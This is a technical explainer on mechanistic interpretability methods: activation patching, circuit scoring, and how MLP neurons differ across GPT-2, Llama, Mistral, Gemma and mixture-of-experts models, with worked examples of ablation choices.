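# Extending mechanistic interpretability from attention heads to MLP neurons and across model families

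## Transformers, circuits and activation patching

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the computations its parts carry out. Early explanations of language models mostly identified attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another. The rest of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of units called neurons. Researchers usually treated the whole MLP as one block or ignored it. Many also studied only GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Newer open models such as Gemma (Google), Mistral (Mistral AI), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) are larger and differ in design, and how far the older findings apply to them has to be tested.

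### Inside a transformer layer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention head and MLP layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; each layer takes a linear reading of it, computes something, and adds the result back. For layer $i$, with attention output $a$ and MLP output $m$:

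$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between token positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream.

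An MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden activation, applies a nonlinear function, and brings the result back to the width of the stream with a matrix called the down-projection. One coordinate of the hidden activation, taken just before the down-projection, is an MLP neuron. Because the down-projection is linear, the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron (leaving out a constant bias):

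$$m = \sum_k h_k \, w_k$$

where $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is a fixed direction in the residual stream. In gated MLPs, the type that Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Qwen use, $h_k$ is the product of two readings of the input, but the sum has the same form. So an MLP layer splits into neurons as cleanly as an attention layer splits into heads, and nothing in the arithmetic obliges anyone to treat it as a block. The obstacle was making sense of the pieces. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly on toy transformers with no MLPs at all, partly because they had had "much less success" in understanding MLP layers, and they called this a major weakness of their work.

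### Circuits and activation patching

Researchers can represent a transformer's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of that graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. The nodes can be whole MLP layers, attention heads or single neurons, depending on how detailed the graph is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) stress that this definition is operational, in that the circuit researchers find also depends on how they select edges and measure success.

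The main evidence that a component belongs to a circuit comes from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". The two prompts line up token by token. The procedure then runs the model three times, illustrated here with invented numbers.

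1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt, stores the activations, and records the logit difference: the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Suppose that "Mary" minus "John" comes to 4.0.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the other prompt. The researcher computes the same quantity, still "Mary" minus "John", and it is now −4.0.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes from there. Suppose that the logit difference rises to −1.6.

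Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1.6 - (-4.0)}{4.0 - (-4.0)} = 0.3$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component and averages the results over many sentence pairs.

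The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses several corruptions of this kind of sentence. The pair above changes both the right answer and its position in the sentence. If the corrupted prompt also swapped the two names in the opening clause, the right answer would change but its position would not, and components that track only position would show no effect. Replacing the second "John" with an unrelated "Alice" instead tests for components that register whether any name repeats. None of these experiments can detect a component that behaves the same on both prompts, such as one that registers that the next word should be a name, however much the model depends on it.

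One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results may differ. Restoring clean activations ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, whereas inserting corrupted ones ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a later component fires only if components A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still wrong, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one at a time has no effect and makes both look irrelevant.

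Logit difference has become the usual metric because it suits the additive design of the residual stream. Each component adds some amount to it, up to a final rescaling. Changes in probability depend on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement in logit difference, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the two logits separately.

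### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known application of these methods, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 examples, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using a method they introduced, path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. This separates the head's direct influence on a later component from influence that passes through other heads.

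They identified 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and attend to the first, while induction heads detect the repetition by another route, using the output of previous token heads. S-inhibition heads pass the result to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to into the output. The other two classes fit the procedure less closely. Negative name movers reduce the score of the right answer, and backup name movers replace the regular ones when those are disabled, so knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

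The S-inhibition heads transmit both the identity of the repeated name and its position. When Wang and colleagues altered these signals, the logit difference was roughly $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, so position counts for more than twice as much as identity. The circuit also suggested that an extra mention of the right name would cause errors, since repetition marks the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such cases, against 0.7% normally and 0.4% in a control with an extra mention of the wrong name. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

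The analysis explained very little about the MLPs. Knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model favoured the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP layer had little effect, but knocking out all of them after the first took the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, but their contribution was still unexplained in 2022. This qualifies the head-level account, because Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by disabling the other heads while leaving every MLP running. Their path patching also let signals between heads pass through the MLPs in between, so a "direct" connection from one head to another may contain MLP computation that nobody had examined.

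### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by disabling the heads outside it and comparing logit differences. The circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46, and so kept 87% of the 3.56. Later work mostly uses a ratio that also subtracts what a fully disabled model would score. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

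$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average logit difference of the intact model, $m(C)$ is its value when one ablates everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when one ablates everything. To ablate a component is to remove its contribution, commonly by setting its activation to its average over a dataset; other replacement values are possible and can change the scores. Completeness applies the same ratio to what is left of the model after ablating the circuit itself:

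$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the model with everything ablated scores 0.5, and the circuit alone scores 3.6. Faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.1 / 3.5, or about 0.89. If the model without the circuit scores 0.85, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.10. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

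Completeness can reveal a failure that faithfulness cannot. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit consisting of only one of them has faithfulness 1, but ablating it changes nothing because the other mechanism still performs the task, so completeness is also 1. Faithfulness can also mislead because a circuit that omits components like the negative name movers may score above 1, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda describe as unsolved.

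Wang and colleagues defined "completeness" differently in the IOI work, requiring the circuit and the model to stay similar after the removal of any subset of the circuit's heads. There are far too many subsets to check, so they sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete by their strictest test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) cites the unreliability of such sampling as a reason to remove the whole circuit and measure what remains. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the ratio given above in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

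### From heads to neurons, and from one model to several

A model has more neurons to search than heads. The total number of each is the number of layers multiplied by the number per layer, and the developers' published configurations give these figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
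| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 8 | 208 | 9,216 | 239,616 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 14,336 | 458,752 |

Patching each attention head in GPT-2 small separately takes 144 runs per sentence pair, while patching each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B takes 458,752. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at different token positions as separate nodes, which gives a 15-token sentence almost 6.9 million nodes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches and refining them, using fast approximations for large models. A second difficulty is that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, although Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the same is true of attention heads. Neuron-level circuits can still be small. For subject-verb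 agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues report near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons.

The other extension is from one model to several families, a family being the models from one developer that share an architecture and training recipe. GPT-2 small is too weak for many tasks of interest. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, it answered none of the addition problems correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B got 96% right. All four models tested can do IOI, with accuracies of 92% for GPT-2 small, 99% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 83% for Gemma 2 2B and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. These accuracies measure only outputs, and models that give the same answer may compute it differently. Components can't be matched across models by number either. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of heads and neurons, but they were trained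 separately, so neuron 5,000 of layer 10 in one has no reason to correspond to the same-numbered neuron in the other.

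## What an MLP neuron is in GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Gemma

GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Gemma differ in how they compute a neuron's activation. Gemma also differs in what happens to the MLP layer's output before it reaches the residual stream. Both differences affect how to interpret patching results and weights.

### Ungated and gated neurons

A GPT-2 neuron has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. Let $x$ be the residual stream vector at one token position after normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size. Leaving out bias terms, neuron $k$ has the activation

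$$h_k = \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x), \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GELU returns almost $z$ for large positive inputs and almost 0 for large negative ones, with a shallow dip to about −0.17 in between. So a GPT-2 neuron can be strongly active only in the positive direction.

In the gated neurons of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the product of two readings takes this form:

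$$h_k = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},k} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU, also known as Swish, has nearly the same shape as GELU but dips slightly lower, to −0.28. A gated MLP that uses SiLU is called SwiGLU. Gemma uses GeGLU, which replaces SiLU with an approximation of GELU. The name "up" can mislead in code because it refers to different projections in the two designs. As Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) note in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, the "up" projection feeds the nonlinearity in GPT-2-style models. In gated models, the "gate" projection feeds the nonlinearity, and the output of the "up" projection is multiplied by the result.

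The second reading can have either sign, and so can the activation. The table follows one invented SwiGLU neuron through five inputs. Its output direction $w_{\text{out}}$ raises the score of the word "review".

| Gate reading | Second reading | SiLU(gate) | Activation | Effect on "review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | strong increase |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | strong decrease |
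| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | slight decrease |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | slight increase |
| −6 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | almost none |

A positive activation adds $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream and a negative one subtracts it. The activations in the second and third rows are both negative. In the second row, the gate is open and the second reading is negative. In the third, the second reading is positive, but a weakly negative gate flips its sign. A GeGLU neuron would behave the same way, but its activation in the third row would be −0.32 instead of −0.54.

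These small flipped values matter in at least some neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, whose output direction is roughly the opposite of "again". On a word like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate is weakly negative and the second reading is positive, so the activation is negative. The neuron therefore subtracts its output direction, which makes "again" more likely.

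Kong and colleagues tested the negative side of the gate at a larger scale. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B, they selected the neurons whose gate readings were distributed least like a bell curve and replaced only the negative readings with zero. Treating 2% of neurons this way doubled the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama and Mistral, while Qwen's doubled at 5%. To match the damage from the top 1%, they had to treat between 20% and 50% of the neurons closest to a bell curve. The top 1% mattered most for judging grammar, while this larger control group mattered more on most general benchmarks. Treating a random 1% did little, so the effect is specific to a minority of neurons. An analysis of only the inputs with the highest activations would miss what those neurons do.

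The sign of a gated neuron is also partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Doubling $w_{\text{in}}$ and halving $w_{\text{out}}$ also leaves the output unchanged but doubles the activation, so raw activations are not comparable between neurons or models until they are multiplied by the length of $w_{\text{out}}$.

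### Where to patch

A gated MLP offers four places to intervene:

- the gate reading, before or after the nonlinearity;
- the second reading;
- their product, which is the neuron's activation;
- the output of the whole layer, after the down-projection.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the first three consists of 14,336 numbers per token position, and the layer output of 4,096.

Patching one factor of a product can give misleading results. Suppose the clean run has a gate reading of 3 and a second reading of 2, which give an activation of 5.72, and the corrupted run has readings of −1 and −2, which give 0.54. Patching the product into the corrupted run restores 5.72. Patching only the gate gives 2.86 × (−2) = −5.72, and patching only the second reading gives −0.54, both further from the clean value than the unpatched 0.54. The two separate effects don't add up to the joint one, and neither is evidence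 that the neuron carries the clean signal. Patching the product is therefore the natural default, and separate patches are useful for the narrower question of which reading changed.

Another issue in choosing between the product and the layer output is whether the basis is privileged. Arora and colleagues, following Elhage and colleagues, call a basis privileged when the architecture encourages features to line up with its coordinates. The layer output of a model like Llama has no such basis. One can fold the per-coordinate gains of the normalisation layers into the weights that read from the residual stream, then apply the same rotation to those weights and to everything the model adds to the stream. Every dot product stays the same, so the model computes the same function, but coordinate 700 of the output now holds a mixture of the original coordinates.

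The hidden activation lacks this freedom because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, SiLU turns the gate readings (2, −2) into (1.76, −0.24), and rotating that pair by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.08). Rotating first gives (2.83, 0), which SiLU turns into (2.67, 0). Because the results differ, changing the surrounding weights cannot compensate for the rotation. The coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication in a gated MLP has the same effect.

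Arora and colleagues obtained much smaller circuits from hidden activations than from layer outputs, and they hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Such a basis makes training more likely to align features with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron.

### Keys, values and the vocabulary

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading MLP layers as key-value memories. A neuron's input weights are a key, and their dot product with the residual stream measures how well the input matches that key. The output weights are the value, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to the match. These keys and values are fixed after training, unlike those in attention, which the model computes from the text.

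A gated neuron has two keys. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models, including Gemma 2, Llama, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5, and found that the two keys are nearly perpendicular in most neurons. Perpendicular keys can still detect the same thing. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two keys responds strongly and positively only in the quarter of the plane where both match, whereas if both keys were (1, 0), it would respond positively across half the plane. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and suggest that it makes detection more precise, though their evidence that the two keys share a meaning comes from hand-picked neurons in late layers.

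One way to interpret a value is to project it onto the vocabulary. Multiplying $w_{\text{out}}$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which the model uses to turn its final vector into logits, gives one number per token, $z = w_{\text{out}}U$. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest numbers. For one OLMo neuron, the top tokens are "review" and related tokens. These numbers measure only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers may use the same direction differently, which is more likely for neurons in early layers. For a polysemantic neuron, the top tokens may also be a mixture of unrelated words.

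ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tries to separate such mixtures. It starts from kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme and the rest unremarkable:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept score high on it. The median one ranked at the 90th percentile of its layers in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. ROTATE therefore looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector $w$ that have high kurtosis:

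1. It learns a rotated copy $v$ of $w$ by minimising $-\lambda\log(1+\text{Kurt}(vU)) + 1 - \cos(v,w)$. The first term rewards a vocabulary reading with a few extreme tokens, and the rest keeps $v$ close to $w$.
2. It records $v$ as a "vocabulary channel" and masks the tokens that dominate it.
3. It repeats the search, 50 times per weight vector in the main experiments, so that each round finds a different channel.

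Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For each channel of the gate weights, a language model wrote a description, then 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. The matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 58–71% of channels in Llama and 46–47% in Gemma. The same was true for 33–49% of features taken from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, and for 17–25% of random channels. Removing a channel from the gate weights moved the activation towards zero on the inputs assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others.

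The comparison with SAEs somewhat favors ROTATE, because those SAEs were trained on residual stream activations and were not designed to split neuron weights. Finding the channels requires no text, but their descriptions were also based on passages that activated them. The main tests used layers chosen because their weights align well with the vocabulary. About half the Gemma channels failed the first test, so a channel's word list is better treated as a hypothesis to check by intervention. The paper leaves the use of channels in circuits to future work.

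### Differences between families that break an analysis

The developers' reports and published configurations give the following settings.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP type | GELU, ungated | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | GeGLU |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, before each sublayer | RMSNorm, before | RMSNorm, before | RMSNorm, before and after |
| Position information | learned vectors | rotary | rotary | rotary |
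| Query heads / key-value heads | 12 / 12 | 32 / 8 | 32 / 8 | 8 / 4 |
| Caps on scores | none | none | none | 50 (attention), 30 (output) |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 128,256 | 32,768 | 256,128 |

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) presents a weight-based analysis that relies on two features of GPT-2's design, LayerNorm and learned position vectors. It uses the weights and a single sample text to identify hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to the general character of a passage, such as one that separates Commonwealth from American English. The method first shifts the embedding weights to have a mean of zero, which is harmless in GPT-2 because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, so this step would change a Llama or Gemma model and has to be left out. The method also splits each head's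 input into a token part and a position part. This works in GPT-2, which adds a learned position vector to each token, but rotary embeddings instead rotate the queries and keys inside attention, leaving no position vector to separate. A version for newer models would have to work out each head's positional preference from the rotated queries and keys.

**Gemma's extra normalisation.** The first Gemma models normalised only the input of each sublayer, according to *Gemma* (2024). *Gemma 2* (2024) added a second RMSNorm on the output, before the result joins the residual stream, and Gemma 3 kept it. What neuron $k$ adds to the stream is then

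$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\odot h_k\,w_{\text{out},k}}{\text{RMS}(m)}$$

where $m$ is the sum over all the layer's neurons and $\gamma$ is a learned vector. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives the equivalent expression for Gemma 2's attention output and notes the fixed 1 in the gain, which code written for Llama would omit.

Projecting $w_{\text{out}}$ directly onto the vocabulary uses the wrong direction here; one must first multiply it by $1+\gamma$. The neurons' contributions also depend on one another through the denominator of the normalisation. Suppose that a layer had two neurons, writing (3, 0) and (0, 4). The root mean square of their sum is 3.54, so the first contributes 0.85 after normalisation. If one ablates the second neuron, the root mean square drops to 2.12 and the first neuron's contribution rises to 1.41, although it still writes (3, 0). Among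 9,216 neurons, removing one usually has a tiny effect, but removing a large group can amplify the contributions of those that remain. A patched run includes this rescaling automatically. To attribute the layer's output to individual neurons in a single run, one can hold the denominator at its recorded value.

**Soft-capping.** Gemma 2 passes its output logits through $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps them between −30 and 30. As a result, the contributions of individual components no longer add up to the logit difference. Raw logits of 4 and 0 come out 3.98 apart, but raw logits of 24 and 20 come out only 2.44 apart, so the same neuron can appear less important on a prompt where all logits are high. Because the cap preserves the order of the logits, researchers usually compute contributions from the logits before the cap, and do the same for every model in a comparison. Gemma 2 also applies a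 similar cap, at 50, to attention scores. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that Gemma 3 drops soft-capping and instead normalises queries and keys before comparing them. A single fixed matrix that combines the query and key weights is then no longer enough to calculate an attention score, because the calculation also needs the size of each query and key on the prompt.

**Local attention.** In Gemma 2, every other layer is local, meaning it can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers for each global one, with a window of 1,024 tokens. Mistral AI's configurations set a 4,096-token window for version 0.1 of Mistral 7B and none for versions 0.2 and 0.3, so a result for "Mistral 7B" needs a version number. These windows don't affect a 15-token sentence. In a long document, a head in a local layer can't read a token outside its window directly, although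 information from that token can still reach it in steps through several layers. An analysis of long prompts should exclude the connections that the window blocks, and a comparison of heads across models should match local layers with local layers.

In GPT-2, each attention head has its own keys and values. In models with grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. Two heads share each set in Gemma 2 2B, and four do in Llama 3.1 8B and all three versions of Mistral 7B. Code that patches "the values of head 5" in these models therefore also affects the other heads that share those values. Patching the head's output avoids this, as does giving each head its own copy of the keys and values before the intervention.

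**Gemma's vocabulary and its neuron count.** A full vocabulary reading of Gemma 2 2B would contain 239,616 neurons times 256,128 tokens, or 61 billion numbers, so in practice one keeps only the top tokens for each neuron. Rare tokens cause trouble as well. Training barely touches some of them, and their extreme vectors can dominate a reading; ROTATE masks them. On the other hand, Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so vocabulary readings make sense for the input weights of early layers, which isn't generally true of Llama 3.1 8B. (Tokenizers also split words differently, which matters when building prompts for several models.)

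*Gemma 2* lists a "feedforward dim" of 18,432 for the 2B model, twice its number of neurons per layer, apparently because it counts the gate and the second reading separately. The parameter count confirms this, since 26 layers with 9,216 neurons each give exactly the 2,024,517,888 non-embedding parameters in the report. Gemma 4 appears to keep the same formulas, as *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), which adapts a small Gemma 4 model, still lists GeGLU and RMSNorm.

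### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

The models so far are dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of its MLP layers with several smaller or parallel MLPs, called experts. As *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) puts it in a brief summary, a learned gate routes inputs across them. This gate, usually called the router, chooses whole experts and is separate from the gate inside each neuron. In the common design the layer's output is

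$$m = \sum_{e \in \text{chosen}} p_e \sum_k h_{e,k}\,w_{\text{out},e,k}$$

where $p_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$. Mixtral 8x7B, from Mistral AI, has eight experts with 14,336 neurons each in every layer and chooses two per token, so 28,672 of a layer's 114,688 neurons run. Larger models can be sparser still. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists DeepSeek-R1 at 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

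Patching requires a neuron to have an activation in both runs. If the router picks expert 3 on the clean prompt and expert 5 on the corrupted one, the neurons of expert 3 have no activation in the corrupted run to overwrite. One option is to force the clean run's routing onto the corrupted run, which isolates the neurons but hides the router's role in the task, if any. Another is to count an unchosen neuron as zero and treat the router's choice as a separate component to patch. Mean ablation also requires choosing whether to count unchosen neurons as zero, because an average over all tokens that includes those zeros can be far smaller than an average over the tokens on which the neuron ran. Even when a neuron runs in both prompts, the routing weight $p_e$ scales its effect, so a change in $p_e$ can look like a change in the neuron. An upstream patch can also make the router switch experts,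 which replaces thousands of neurons at once, and a gradient taken at the original input does not capture this jump.

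## Intervening on neurons: replacement values, group effects and controls

Researchers knock out a neuron by replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can make the same neuron look essential or irrelevant. The effect of knocking out a group of neurons also may not equal the sum of the effects of knocking out each one alone.

### What to write in place of an activation

Researchers use four kinds of replacement:

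- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which tests whether the output depends on the neuron writing anything at all.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a set of prompts, which tests whether the output depends on how this activation departs from the average.
- Resampling writes the value the neuron takes on another prompt, usually a random one from the same task. It tests whether the output depends on what distinguishes this prompt from others of its kind.
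- Patching from a chosen source writes the value from one particular prompt. Because that prompt has a known answer of its own, the researcher can check whether the output moves towards that answer as well as away from the original one.

The table shows how the first three can give different results. Each of these invented neurons adds 0.4 to the logit difference per unit of activation. The task has four questions, and the researcher intervenes on question 1. The mean covers all four questions, and the resampled value comes from question 2.

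| Neuron | Activation on questions 1 to 4 | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 3, 0, 0, 0 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Signed | 2, −2, 2, −2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Silent on question 1 | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |

The model relies on the constant neuron, but that neuron can't explain why its answers differ between questions. Only zero ablation detects this reliance. Zero ablation leaves the silent neuron unchanged, while the other two methods add activity that was absent from the original run. Only a gated MLP can produce the signed neuron at this strength. Resampling that neuron from question 3 instead of question 2 would have had no effect, so one resampled value is not enough.

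The effect of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. If the constant neuron averages 0.1 over general text, replacing its activation of 2.5 with that average causes a drop of 0.96, almost as large as the drop from zero ablation.

Early projects mostly replaced activations with zeros or dataset means. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records the objection that both push a model too far from activations that could occur. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally prefer values from a corrupted prompt. Zero ablation is still used when there is no contrasting prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, includes it for that case, with a warning that it is out of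 distribution, meaning that it puts the model in states unlike those produced by ordinary inputs.

The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared swapping key words for similar ones with adding random noise to the vectors of those words. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak in the effects around layer 16, while swapping words produced a much weaker one. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

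In the indirect-object task, noise made one duplicate token head appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Under noise, the head largely lost its usual attention to the repeated name, which suggests that the corruption broke the mechanism under study. The choice of metric also affected the results. With swapped names instead of noise, logit difference detected both negative name mover heads, but probability missed one.

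### Why knocking out and restoring give different answers

Replacing a single neuron's clean activation with its corrupted value (noising) misses both members of a pair when either one is enough, and restoring a single neuron's clean value in the corrupted run (denoising) misses both when the model needs the two together. For example, suppose that neurons A and B both have activation 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. They feed a later neuron C, and the logit difference is 4C. In an OR circuit, C = min(A + B, 1), so noising either neuron alone leaves the logit difference at 4, while denoising either one raises it from 0 to 4. In an AND circuit, C = max(A + B − 1, 0), so noising either neuron alone lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, while denoising either one leaves it at 0.

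| Circuit | Knock out A | Knock out A and B | Restore A | Restore A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| AND | −4 | −4 | 0 | +4 |

B alone behaves exactly like A. If $\Delta(S)$ is the drop in logit difference from knocking out a set $S$, the interaction between the two neurons is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\})$$

This gives 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 for the OR circuit and 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 for the AND circuit. The result would be 0 for two neurons that each write directly to the output, because their contributions add up.

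With more neurons, both single-neuron tests can fail. Suppose ten neurons each write 1, and C switches on when the total reaches 5. Knocking out one neuron leaves a total of 9, and restoring one gives a total of 1, so neither changes C. The researcher would have to knock out six neurons or restore five to change C. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, Zhang and Nanda found a more pronounced peak when they restored several MLP layers together than when they restored each layer separately and added up the effects.

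Single-neuron effects can also be small even when the neurons don't interact. If 200 neurons contribute equally to a logit difference of 4, each accounts for 0.02. Many experiments run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Rounding can therefore hide an effect of 0.02.

Restoring activations is also biased towards late components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the score of "Prize" when it detects both words. If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, knocking out components identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Restoring them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the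 result of the earlier steps. Finding that a late neuron is sufficient is therefore weak evidence about where the model computed the answer.

### Self-repair

Ablating a component can also have little effect because the rest of the model compensates for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred next token with every other component held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the researcher ablates the layer and everything downstream recomputes. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though damage from an ablation can spread to later layers.

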